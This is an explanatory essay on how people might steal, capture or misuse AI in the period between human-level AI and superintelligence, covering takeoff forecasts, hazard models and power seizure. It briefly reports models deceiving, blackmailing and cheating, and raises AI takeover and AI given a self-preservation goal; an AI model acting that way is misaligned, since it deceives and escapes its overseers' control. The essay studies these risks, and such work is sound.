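# Theft, capture and misuse of AI between human level and superintelligence

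## What the period between human-level AI and superintelligence is

Human-level AI, which researchers often call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, though it may be better at some tasks and worse at others. Superintelligence, which they often call artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The transition period is the time between the two.

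Some writers think people could do more harm with AI during this period than before or after it. An AI could by then do the work of many skilled employees, which would make it worth stealing or seizing, but its security and the laws that might restrain whoever controls it could still be those designed for weaker AI. The argument covers misuse, in which people deliberately cause serious harm with an AI that does what they ask. It also covers capture, in which a person, group or government gains control of an advanced AI or its developer and uses it to take or keep power. Other writers expect the worst danger to come later, or from the AI itself, and some think the fears are overstated.

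Until recently, AI beyond human level was mostly a subject for philosophers. In *What comes after AGI?* (2026), Tim Genewein, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, describes it as becoming a subject for experiments and governance. Google DeepMind is one of the companies trying to build such systems.

### Where the period begins and ends

When the period starts and ends depends on the definitions used. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts AGI at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Both standards are probably lower than "about as well as skilled people". *From AGI to ASI* sets a much higher standard for superintelligence, which must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a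 single problem with 2010 technology, and must finish perhaps ten times faster. A system that only matched experts in every field would fall between that paper's thresholds for AGI and superintelligence. The same course of events therefore contains a longer transition under its definitions than under those given above, so two forecasts of the transition's length may refer to different periods.

A harder difficulty is that AI does not improve evenly. Ethan Mollick and several co-authors coined the phrase "jagged frontier" for this in 2023, as Mollick recalls in *The Shape of AI*: a model does some work superbly and fails at other work that looks no harder to a person. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it. For each task *i*, take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ*, and divide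 by the standard deviation *σ* of the human scores:

*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ

The result is how far the model scores above or below people, in units of how much people differ from one another. Morris and colleagues cap it at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result cannot outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these capped values across all the tasks. An index of zero means the model is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same amount on every task.

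The worked example uses two tasks and two models that newer ones have since overtaken. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 above the human average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, for an index of 0.91. The newer model was both better and more even, but two tasks are too few to establish a trend.

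A model can match people on average while lacking some ordinary ability altogether, so Morris and colleagues track the floor of general ability separately from the spikes that rise above it. They think high enough spikes could transform society long before the floor reaches human level. For misuse, that seems right up to a point. Someone who wants to break into a power company's network needs a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and it doesn't matter if that model is bad at unrelated tasks. But Morris and colleagues also observe that catastrophic acts rarely rest on one narrow skill. An attack with a biological weapon, for example, takes reasoning, planning and specialist knowledge together. A model with uneven abilities still needs a person to fill its gaps. That lowers the risk that the model slips out of human control, but it does much less to lower the risk from a person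 who fills those gaps in order to do harm.

The unevenness may last, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025. Many people expect it to go away because AI that can automate AI research could then fix its own weaknesses. Toner gives several reasons for doubt. Developers can train a model hard on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and code, but nobody has a quick check for business strategy. A code base is text that fits straight into a model's input, whereas the knowledge needed to run a university's grant accounts is scattered among outdated documents and colleagues one has to know to ask. Some settings contain opponents who are trying to make the model fail, and some work is physical. Toner accepts that AI may eventually outdo people at most or all things, and asks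 for more attention to the order in which abilities arrive. If Toner is right, superintelligence will have no clear arrival date either, because AI could be far better than any mathematician at mathematics while still being worse than an experienced office manager at running an office.

Testing is one way to try to set the period's boundaries. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) sets out profiles that compare a system with a sample of people on ten cognitive faculties. It distinguishes a system above the median on all ten from one in the 99th percentile on all ten. Both levels are usable markers, although the second is still short of superintelligence as defined here. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human cognition as the standard, arguing that it is not general in any meaningful way and that tests should measure how fast a system adapts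 to new tasks. This objection weakens forecasts that depend on a date for "AGI". It matters less for misuse, which depends on the particular harmful things an AI can do and on who has it.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

Some industry leaders say that the period has already begun. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said much the same of his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. The society's evidence also shows that a model's test score can depend heavily on the software around it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps.

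In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI roughly as AI that equals most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer. Mollick judges that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition.

AI is strongest in software and mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list some of the year's results: a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. AI also found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a very widely used operating system, and drafted the repairs. These flaws let someone with limited access to a machine gain more, so the skill of finding them would also be useful to an attacker.

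AI performance is more uneven on open-ended work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, tested leading models on its own staff's tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two averaged 65% against the standard Epoch sets for people. A month later, after newer models had appeared, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met that standard. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for a first attempt. The leading models also differ in their strengths. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that, on Epoch's indices, GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in mathematics and behind it in software engineering.

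The leading laboratories also have stronger models than the ones they have released. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof, for instance, came from a system running a non-public Anthropic model, according to The Quantum Insider in November 2026. So the transition period is probably close to starting, or has already started in software and mathematics, and outsiders find out late.

### Harm by people and harm by the AI

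An AI could do great damage without anyone intending it. Researchers call an AI misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers intend. *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, separates loss of control to a misaligned or "rogue" AI from three dangers in which people remain in control of the AI: adversaries using AI for weapons or cyberattacks, manipulation of democratic politics, and a seizure of power by whoever controls the first superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) similarly distinguishes AI takeover from human takeover.

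The distinction matters because the remedies differ and can work against each other. In Bengio's example, winning a race to build AGI before an adversary does might keep the technology out of hostile hands, but the race would make both a rogue AI and a domestic power grab more likely. Alignment research protects against an AI with aims of its own, but an AI that faithfully follows orders is what a thief or a usurper would want, unless its developer has also trained it to refuse them. The claim that AI is most dangerous in human hands during the transition concerns obedient AI, so evidence about rogue AI bears on it only indirectly.

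Misuse can lead to loss of control, so the two are not entirely separate. Bengio notes, for example, that some people would like to see AI replace humanity and might give a system the goal of preserving itself.

### Using a model and holding a copy

Most people use the strongest models through a company's service. They send a request, and the company runs the model on its own computers and sends back an answer. The company can block requests, keep records, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts.

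Someone who holds a copy of a model is free of the company's checks and can train the model further, for example to remove the refusals that its developer trained in. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training and stored in computer files. Programs can be copied perfectly, as Genewein and colleagues stress, and the same AI will run on any digital computer with enough power. Whoever copies the weights therefore has the whole model, and the owner still has it too. Some developers publish their weights deliberately. Anyone may download such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. Bengio gives the example of Llama-3.1, a leading open model of its day, which a malicious user could probably have specialised for political persuasion.

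The other ingredient is compute, the chips and running time needed to train or run AI. Training is the expensive part. Bengio writes that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, after which many copies can run at once and do the work of hundreds of thousands of people. Someone who steals a trained model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay to run it, and with only a few chips can run only a few copies.

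But Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload drops at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Better chips account for about 1.5-fold a year and more efficient methods for the rest. Someone with an old stolen copy would get only part of the savings, because some of those methods are built into newer models.

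### Four durations, and why their order matters

How dangerous the transition is depends on four lengths of time.

- Takeoff is the growth of AI from about human level to superintelligence, and its duration is the length of the transition itself. Some experts, Bengio reports, expect a few months to a few years.
- The diffusion lag is the time between a capability first appearing at a leading developer and becoming widely available. Toner's name for it is the adaptation buffer, because society can use the time to prepare.
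- The time to secure the models is how long developers need before even very capable attackers cannot steal the weights.
- The time to adapt is how long everyone else needs to repair software, build defences, and change laws and institutions.

None of these durations settles much on its own. Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI arrives today, takeoff lasts four years, the diffusion lag is one year, and society needs two years to secure the models and three to adapt. From the end of year one until the end of year three, human-level AI is widely available to a society that is not ready for it. A thief could get it during the first year, because the models stay easy to steal until the end of year two. If takeoff lasts six months instead and nothing else changes, the leading developer has superintelligence before human-level AI has spread to anyone by ordinary means. Misuse by the general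 public has hardly begun, and the pressing question is who controls that developer or who, if anyone, has stolen its models during those six months.

Work on security and adaptation can start before human-level AI arrives, which leaves less to do afterwards. Some of this work probably has to start early. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreeing to share power and fixing slow institutions are feasible only in advance, because people and their procedures do not speed up when technology does. In their example, if the twentieth century had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

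### Karnofsky's three phases

An influential earlier account, written in 2022 by Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, orders the dangers differently. He analysed what he called the deployment problem, which is how and when to build and release powerful AI while unsure how safe it is and how close others are to building their own. He imagined a careful company that was about a year from building AI powerful enough to transform the world and had between six months and two years before anyone else could deploy similar AI.

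In Karnofsky's first phase, nobody has AI that is both that powerful and reliably aligned. The company works on alignment, guards its weights and seeks deals with rivals to slow the race. The second phase begins when the company has such AI. Less careful developers may still release misaligned systems, so the company and an international agency use the safe AI to find security holes, strengthen defences and watch for dangerous projects. Karnofsky treats human misuse, including attempts by people or governments to seize lasting power, as the main danger only in the third phase, when the risk of a world run by misaligned AI is very low.

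He also considers misuse before that. He wants strong security from the start, but his chief worry about theft is that an incautious thief would deploy a model that is not yet safe. For the second phase, he proposes limiting who gets advanced systems and training those systems to resist abuse, and he says the topic is relatively unexplored.

Karnofsky's phases are defined by how well AI is aligned, while the transition period is defined by how capable it is, so they need not begin or end together. His third phase could begin during the transition or well after superintelligence, since he allows that several generations of AI may have helped build their successors by then. Whether misuse can become the main danger before the third phase depends on how much alignment misuse requires. Karnofsky's careful company wants strong grounds for confidence before it deploys anything, but a thief or would-be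 dictator may accept a model that usually follows instructions.

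## Why misuse might be most dangerous in between

The argument that misuse would be at its worst during the transition has five premises:

1. AI is already valuable to an attacker, because it can do the work of skilled people whom the attacker could never hire.
2. It serves whoever holds it.
3. It cannot yet secure its own developer's computers, or the rest of the world, against attack.
4. Few institutions have adjusted to it.
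5. Whoever reaches superintelligence first may gain lasting power. People can see this coming, so they have a strong reason to steal or seize the AI that leads there.

Before this period, AI is worth less to an attacker, and superintelligence looks too distant to fight over. After it, superintelligence may be guarding the computers it runs on, and the race to build it is over. The argument depends on all five premises being true at once for a while, but some of them could be true for much longer than the transition lasts.

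### Which premises are specific to the period

Killing on a huge scale takes both motive and ability. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that people rarely have both. He points out that someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. There are exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. But most people who would like to kill at random lack the skill to do it on that scale. An AI could talk such a person through the work over weeks or months, as technical support staff talk a customer through a repair.

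Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. So AI becomes useful to attackers before it reaches human level, and more useful afterwards. Amodei also takes seriously the possibility that few people would attempt a biological attack. The attacker may well be infected, and most disturbed people lack the patience for the months of careful work required. He thinks attacks probably won't start as soon as they become widely possible, but that the risk of a major one is serious over millions of people and a few years.

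Obedience is not specific to this period either, since ordinary software also works for whoever has it. Amodei asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of 50 million AIs that, for the purposes of misuse, behave like mercenaries. Each is far more capable than any Nobel laureate, so the image fits the later part of the transition better than the start.

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this may not help much. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, doubts that a model's good character could stop a seizure of power. He notes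 that a model inside a classified facility sees very little of the outside world, so it may not know that it is helping with a coup. Military users will also press for models that refuse less.

Models also sometimes disobey the people who hold them. Amodei lists deception, blackmail and cheating among the behaviours researchers have seen. It is an open question whether superintelligence will be obedient. If it is, misuse can continue after the transition, whereas a disobedient superintelligence may reduce misuse, but only because nobody would be in control.

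The third premise, that AI cannot yet provide security, fits the period well for software. Barak expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, because it makes fixing bugs cheap and could give a small business the round-the-clock security staff it cannot afford today. But he concedes that attackers may adopt AI sooner, which would create the temporary gap in security that the argument requires. That gap would be harder to close in biology. Amodei observes that a pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across whole populations. Even if a superintelligence could design a vaccine in an afternoon, people would still have to manufacture and administer it.

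Institutions lag for reasons that have little to do with how capable AI is. Barak writes that in the United States, the laws that restrain government did not anticipate surveillance by AI, and the courts and Congress have been much slower than the executive to adapt to the technology. Amodei gives the example that it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation held in public. People were protected because nobody could listen to all the recordings, but AI can. That gap in the law will last until legislators close it, however capable AI is by then. After a short takeoff, institutions might be further behind at the end of the transition than they were at the beginning.

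The last premise is the most closely tied to the transition. Each generation of AI can help design the next, so Amodei fears that the leader's advantage could grow until nobody can catch up. A government that believed this, rightly or wrongly, might take risks to get a human-level model that it would never take for a merely useful tool. Once somebody has superintelligence, the motive to be first disappears, although others may still want to steal it.

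People have some choice over how fiercely they compete. Amodei calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very hard to restrain it. *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence*, written for the UIC Law Library, objects that he treats the commercial race as a force of nature, when leaders like him choose to take part in it. If that is right, companies and governments could weaken this motive by agreement before the race ends.

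### A simple model

A small model helps to pin down what "most dangerous" means. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let the hazard *h* be the expected number of AI-assisted catastrophes per year at a given moment:

*h* = *n* × *a* × *p*

Here *n* is the number of actors with access to a dangerous AI, *a* is the number of attempts each makes per year, and *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If 1,000 actors have access, each makes one attempt a century on average, and 1% of attempts succeed, the hazard is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1, or 10% a year. Three governments that each try once a year, with a one-in-thirty chance of success each time, produce the same hazard.

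To find the total risk, divide the period into many short intervals of length *dt*. The chance of getting through one of them without a catastrophe is 1 − *h dt*. Multiplying these chances together gives the chance of getting through them all, which approaches exp(−∫*h dt*) as the intervals shrink. The total risk *R* is the rest:

*R* = 1 − exp(−∫*h dt*)

A hazard of 10% a year for one year and a hazard of 2% a year for five years both make the integral 0.1, so *R* is about 9.5% in each case. (*R* is slightly below 10% because it is the chance of at least one catastrophe, and there is a small chance of more than one.) Halving the time spent in danger therefore reduces *R* as much as halving the hazard per year, provided that hurrying doesn't itself raise the hazard.

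Now let access spread from 10 actors to 1,000, with each actor making an attempt once every ten years:

| Stage | Actors with access | Hazard if 1% of attempts always succeed | Hazard if defences cut success to 0.01% by the late stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 1% a year | 1% a year |
| Middle | 100 | 10% a year | 10% a year |
| Late | 1,000 | 100% a year | 1% a year |

A hazard of 100% a year means one catastrophe a year on average, or a 63% chance of at least one in any given year. In the right-hand column the hazard rises and then falls. It falls because, between the middle and late stages, access grows tenfold but defenders make each attempt a hundred times less likely to succeed. The hazard could also fall if governments restrict access, or if fewer people try because the race is over or they expect to be caught. If none of this happens, the hazard keeps rising as copies spread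 and become cheaper to run.

The hazard of a *new* seizure of power can also fall close to zero for a bad reason, if one group has already seized lasting power and nobody else is in a position to do so. Amodei worries about a regime of this kind, whose surveillance and automated weapons would make it extremely hard to overthrow.

The transition could be the most dangerous period per year and still account for less than half of the total risk from misuse, if it is short. A hazard rate of 10% a year for two years gives a total risk of 18%, while a rate of 0.5% a year for a century gives 39%.

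The model leaves a lot out. It treats attempts as independent, but a first attack might inspire imitators or provoke a crackdown. It also counts every catastrophe as equally bad.

### Does the danger pass?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines how a technology could make the world dangerous and what would make it safe again. He imagines that physicists had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. They could not have kept the method secret forever, and no government could have eliminated glass. Most people would never use such a weapon, but the few who did, out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what happened, would be enough to destroy many cities.

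Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to stop almost every serious crime, and the world has no reliable way to solve global problems. People's motives also vary widely, and some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

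Two of his categories correspond to different ways the hazard in the model above can be high. In a "Type-1" vulnerability, very many people can cause mass destruction and a tiny fraction of them do. An open-weight model that could guide an amateur through making a plague would be an example. In a "Type-2a" vulnerability, a few powerful actors have that ability and strong incentives to use it. A race between governments to seize the leading AI developer would be closer to this type.

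Bostrom also shows why severity matters. If any five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a pathogen that kills billions, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years, because only one group would need to succeed.

On this account, a period of vulnerability begins when someone discovers the easy method. It ends when people can afford adequate protection, or when they lose the technology. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently, although far stronger policing and global governance might still prevent a disaster. Misuse would therefore peak during the transition only if superintelligence brought either protection or this kind of control. But a dictator would also want surveillance that could catch every would-be bioterrorist, and Amodei warns that an overreaction to AI-driven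 terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state.

The hope that humanity will reach safety predates all of this work. The astronomer Carl Sagan pictured civilisations on many worlds discovering science and gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some set limits and survive what he called "the time of perils", while others perish. Amodei's title comes from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which a character wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". The philosopher Toby Ord took up Sagan's idea in a 2020 book, where he estimated a one in six chance that an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, would occur by 2100. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wise enough to handle its power.

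In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that safety will follow the perilous period. He supposes that humanity faces a risk *r* in each of *N* perilous centuries, after which the risk drops to a much lower level. The chance of reaching safety is then (1 − *r*)^*N*. If the risk is 20% per century, the chance is 64% for a peril lasting two centuries and about 11% for one lasting ten.

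He then asks how valuable it would be to cut this century's risk by a tenth. If the perilous period lasts two centuries and the risk afterwards is 0.01% per century, the cut is worth as much as 160 centuries of human life at today's value. If the risk afterwards is 1% per century, it is worth only 1.6 centuries. The case for treating the present as uniquely important therefore depends heavily on how safe the future will be.

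Thorstad points out that people who think the risk is high now usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will go up. To expect it to fall, one has to believe that people will soon learn to manage the danger, and he finds the usual grounds for that belief weak:

- Ord and Sagan appeal to growing wisdom, but neither gives much detail about where it would come from or how it would cut risk so steeply.
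- Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they do on a cleaner environment. His model makes consumption the source of the risk, whereas most of those who worry about extinction blame technology. It also assumes that societies allocate their resources in the best possible way, and countries tend to leave the cost of global safety to one another.
- Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at only one in ten thousand this century.

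Safety research can also create dangers. For example, a system that could deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could be used to deflect one towards it.

Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) still calls the time of perils a "questionable empirical assumption". But he has not refuted the argument about the transition, because in 2022 he set aside the mechanism it relies on. A footnote mentions the possibility, which he traces to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that advanced AI could end the peril by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks. Thorstad does not pursue this because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. Anyone who expects misuse to decline after the transition still has to answer his challenge by explaining how superintelligence would reduce it. A single entity with that much control would also be hard to distinguish from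 the result of a successful capture.

Misuse might well keep getting more dangerous as AI reaches superintelligence. An obedient superintelligence would be a stronger weapon than human-level AI, and it might make new kinds of attack possible. Amodei's example is "mirror life", organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life. Possibly no organism on Earth could digest them, so they could spread unchecked. Some scientists think people could create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades, and Amodei suggests that an AI far more capable than those of early 2026 could work out how to make them much sooner.

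Barak suggests that if intelligence scales with compute, and well-meaning actors have much more compute than malicious ones, many contests that now favour attackers could come to favour defenders. This would help against terrorists and small-scale thieves, but not against a malicious person who controls the largest datacentres. Misuse by people with little compute may therefore decline after the transition, while misuse by the few who control the most remains as dangerous or becomes more so.

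### Misuse compared with AI takeover

Some people who expect AI to take over consider misuse a minor problem by comparison. They argue that killing everyone, with a pathogen for instance, would take extensive planning, and that hardly any human would want to do it, since the planners would die too. An AI with its own aims might not share that reluctance. A stolen model running on a few chips would also be much weaker than the same model running on the world's largest clusters. If a stolen copy could end civilisation, its developer's copies could have done so years earlier. Anyone who fears that people will destroy the world with a weaker AI must therefore explain why a smarter one hasn't already done it. A few see some value in smaller disasters, because these might build support for stopping AI development.

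This is a good argument about extinction, but it is much weaker for seizures of power, because a would-be dictator wants to survive and has strong reason to plan carefully. It also doesn't cover catastrophes that fall short of extinction but would easily meet Bostrom's threshold of 15% of the world's population. Some of the worst kinds of help take very little compute, since someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs the model only for a short time.

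The claim that the developer's own copies would strike first also assumes that those copies are hostile. If they are obedient, no takeover happens and the thief's copy is as dangerous as before. Amodei accepts that misalignment is a real risk but denies that training inevitably produces AI that seeks power. He thinks models learn a range of humanlike characters from human writing, rather than a single goal they pursue above all else. Misuse could also do serious damage at an earlier stage, when AI is less capable, because a person can supply the goal and much of the judgement.

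How the dangers of misuse and misalignment compare depends mostly on how likely misalignment is, which the argument about misuse doesn't establish. Someone who thinks a hostile superintelligence is the probable outcome can consistently treat misuse as a small part of extinction risk and still expect it to cause most of the lesser disasters along the way.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption behind this argument. They don't think AI could be, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people working with AI's help. They prefer to talk about power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and they think people can decide how much of it to give AI. They also expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly. Electricity, for example, did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central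 power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, there is no sudden advantage to fight over, and no special period between human-level AI and something far beyond it. Misuse would be a continuing problem, like computer crime, without a peak. They would put the main defences "downstream" of the model, at the points where an attacker has to act. Email filters and secure browsers can stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, and suppliers can screen orders for the ingredients of a biological weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because that would concentrate power and could deprive defenders of good tools.

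The evidence for slow adoption comes from organisations trying to do useful work. A hospital has to test an AI before trusting it with patients, but a criminal can put up with a system that often fails and doesn't need a regulator's approval. Slow adoption might therefore hold back defenders more than attackers, which would support the premise that institutions lag behind. Barak notes that many hospitals and city halls already cannot afford the staff to keep their software up to date. Downstream defences can also fail. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu.

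Part of the case is also out of date. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared to be modest, which is hard to maintain after a year in which AI translated a 500,000-line program in under two weeks. This doesn't undermine their main argument, that institutions would slow AI's impact however fast the underlying methods improved. But their analysis leaves out military AI, which is probably where a government trying to seize power would start.

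Narayanan and Kapoor write that encouraging open-source AI would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if they are wrong. Restricting AI to a few developers might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, it would increase the concentration of power that they fear.

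## How quickly AI could go from human level to far beyond it

Most people who expect a short transition expect AI to take over the research that improves AI. Each model would then help build a better one sooner. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion if progress keeps accelerating without extra chips. Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that AI able to do this research could cause one.

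Even when AI improves AI, progress accelerates only if the AI's ability to do research grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas, so each improvement may take more work than the last. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* discusses the conditions for acceleration.

### The feedback loop in two equations

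Suppose AI does all of a developer's research, and the developer has a fixed number of chips. Let *S* be the level of its software, measured by how much research its AIs can do on those chips in a month. Let *K* be the total amount of research so far. Then:

*S* = *K*^*r*

d*K*/d*t* = *S*

The number *r* is the return on research. Doubling the total research doubles the software level if *r* is 1, raises it by only 62% if *r* is 0.7, and nearly triples it if *r* is 1.5. The second equation adds feedback, since better software does new research proportionally faster.

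For *S* to double, *K* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The research needed is proportional to *K*, and the AIs do it at a speed of *K*^*r*, so the time it takes is proportional to *K*^(1−*r*). Each doubling starts from a *K* that is 2^(1/*r*) times larger than at the start of the previous one, so it takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long. Doublings get shorter if *r* is above 1 and longer if *r* is below 1.

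If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these times:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Three doublings (8-fold) | Ten doublings (1,024-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.70 | 13 months | 19 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 15 months | 26 months |
| 1 | 1 | 18 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 22 months | 12 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 25 months | 27 years |

Nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence. If it takes three, the value of *r* changes the length of the transition by only a factor of two. If it takes ten, the transition could last less than two years or more than a generation, depending on *r*.

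The model also breaks down eventually. At *r* = 1.5, software would become infinitely good after about 29 months. Real software must reach some limit before that, so *r* has to fall at some point, and the model applies only until then.

### How researchers estimate *r*

One approach, which Davidson and Houlden take in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, relies mainly on past gains in how efficiently AI reaches a given level of performance. Eth and Davidson think such evidence suggests that the loop of AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns.

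The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried two other approaches and got very different answers. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, came with a model in which each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last. That corresponds to an *r* of about 2.1 in the equations above. The forecasters had worked backwards to the 0.7 figure from a single guess about how long people without AI's help would need to get from one milestone to the next.

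The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) looks instead at "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. In its median case, if only taste improved, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.8. Doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in the earlier model. Within eight months, the same group's central estimate fell from well above the critical value of 1 to below it.

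Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The group inferred this rate from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various other measures. This evidence is indirect, and few people know how to measure research taste even in human researchers.

Davidson interviewed people about how far AI's efficiency could exceed the human brain's before reaching its limits, and described their estimates as especially speculative. When a reader objected that the range was too narrow, he agreed that it should be much wider, which would put more probability on very dramatic intelligence explosions.

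All of these estimates extrapolate from a period when people did most of the research and had more chips each year. An *r* measured under those conditions may not hold when AI does the research and the number of chips is fixed.

### Forecasts of how long it will take

Published forecasts start and end at different points, and none runs exactly from human-level AI to superintelligence as defined here.

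Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that the second AI would need 10,000 times as much "effective compute", which combines the amount of compute with the quality of the algorithms. He then simulated how long the largest training run would take to grow that much, allowing for rising investment, and got a median of three years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which varies the model's assumptions at random over many runs, gives a median of 3.6 years. The essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* adds that he expected significantly superhuman AI within a year of full automation, which is the part of his forecast closest to the transition period.

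AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* begins with a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster, and is cheap enough to run in many copies. The next milestones are an AI that matches the best human AI researcher, one that is vastly better than any human researcher, and superintelligence. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long people would need on their own, and then how much AI would speed them up. For example, if people needed ten years for a step and AI made research 20 times faster on average, the step would take six months. *AI 2027* found it plausible that going from superhuman coder to superintelligence would take about a year.

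The AI Futures Model starts at a similar point, when AI could replace a developer's entire coding staff. For Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within one year of that point and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI that helps to design and make chips. Superintelligence here means an AI that, at virtually every cognitive task, leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. That is a much easier standard than Genewein and colleagues set.

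| Forecast | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI that could do all of them | Median of 3 years |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 (Lifland's view) | Fully automated coding | Superintelligence | 30% chance in under 1 year, 60% in under 3 |

Because AI is unusually good at software, it will probably automate coding before it reaches human level in most other work. The transition would then be shorter than in the last two forecasts.

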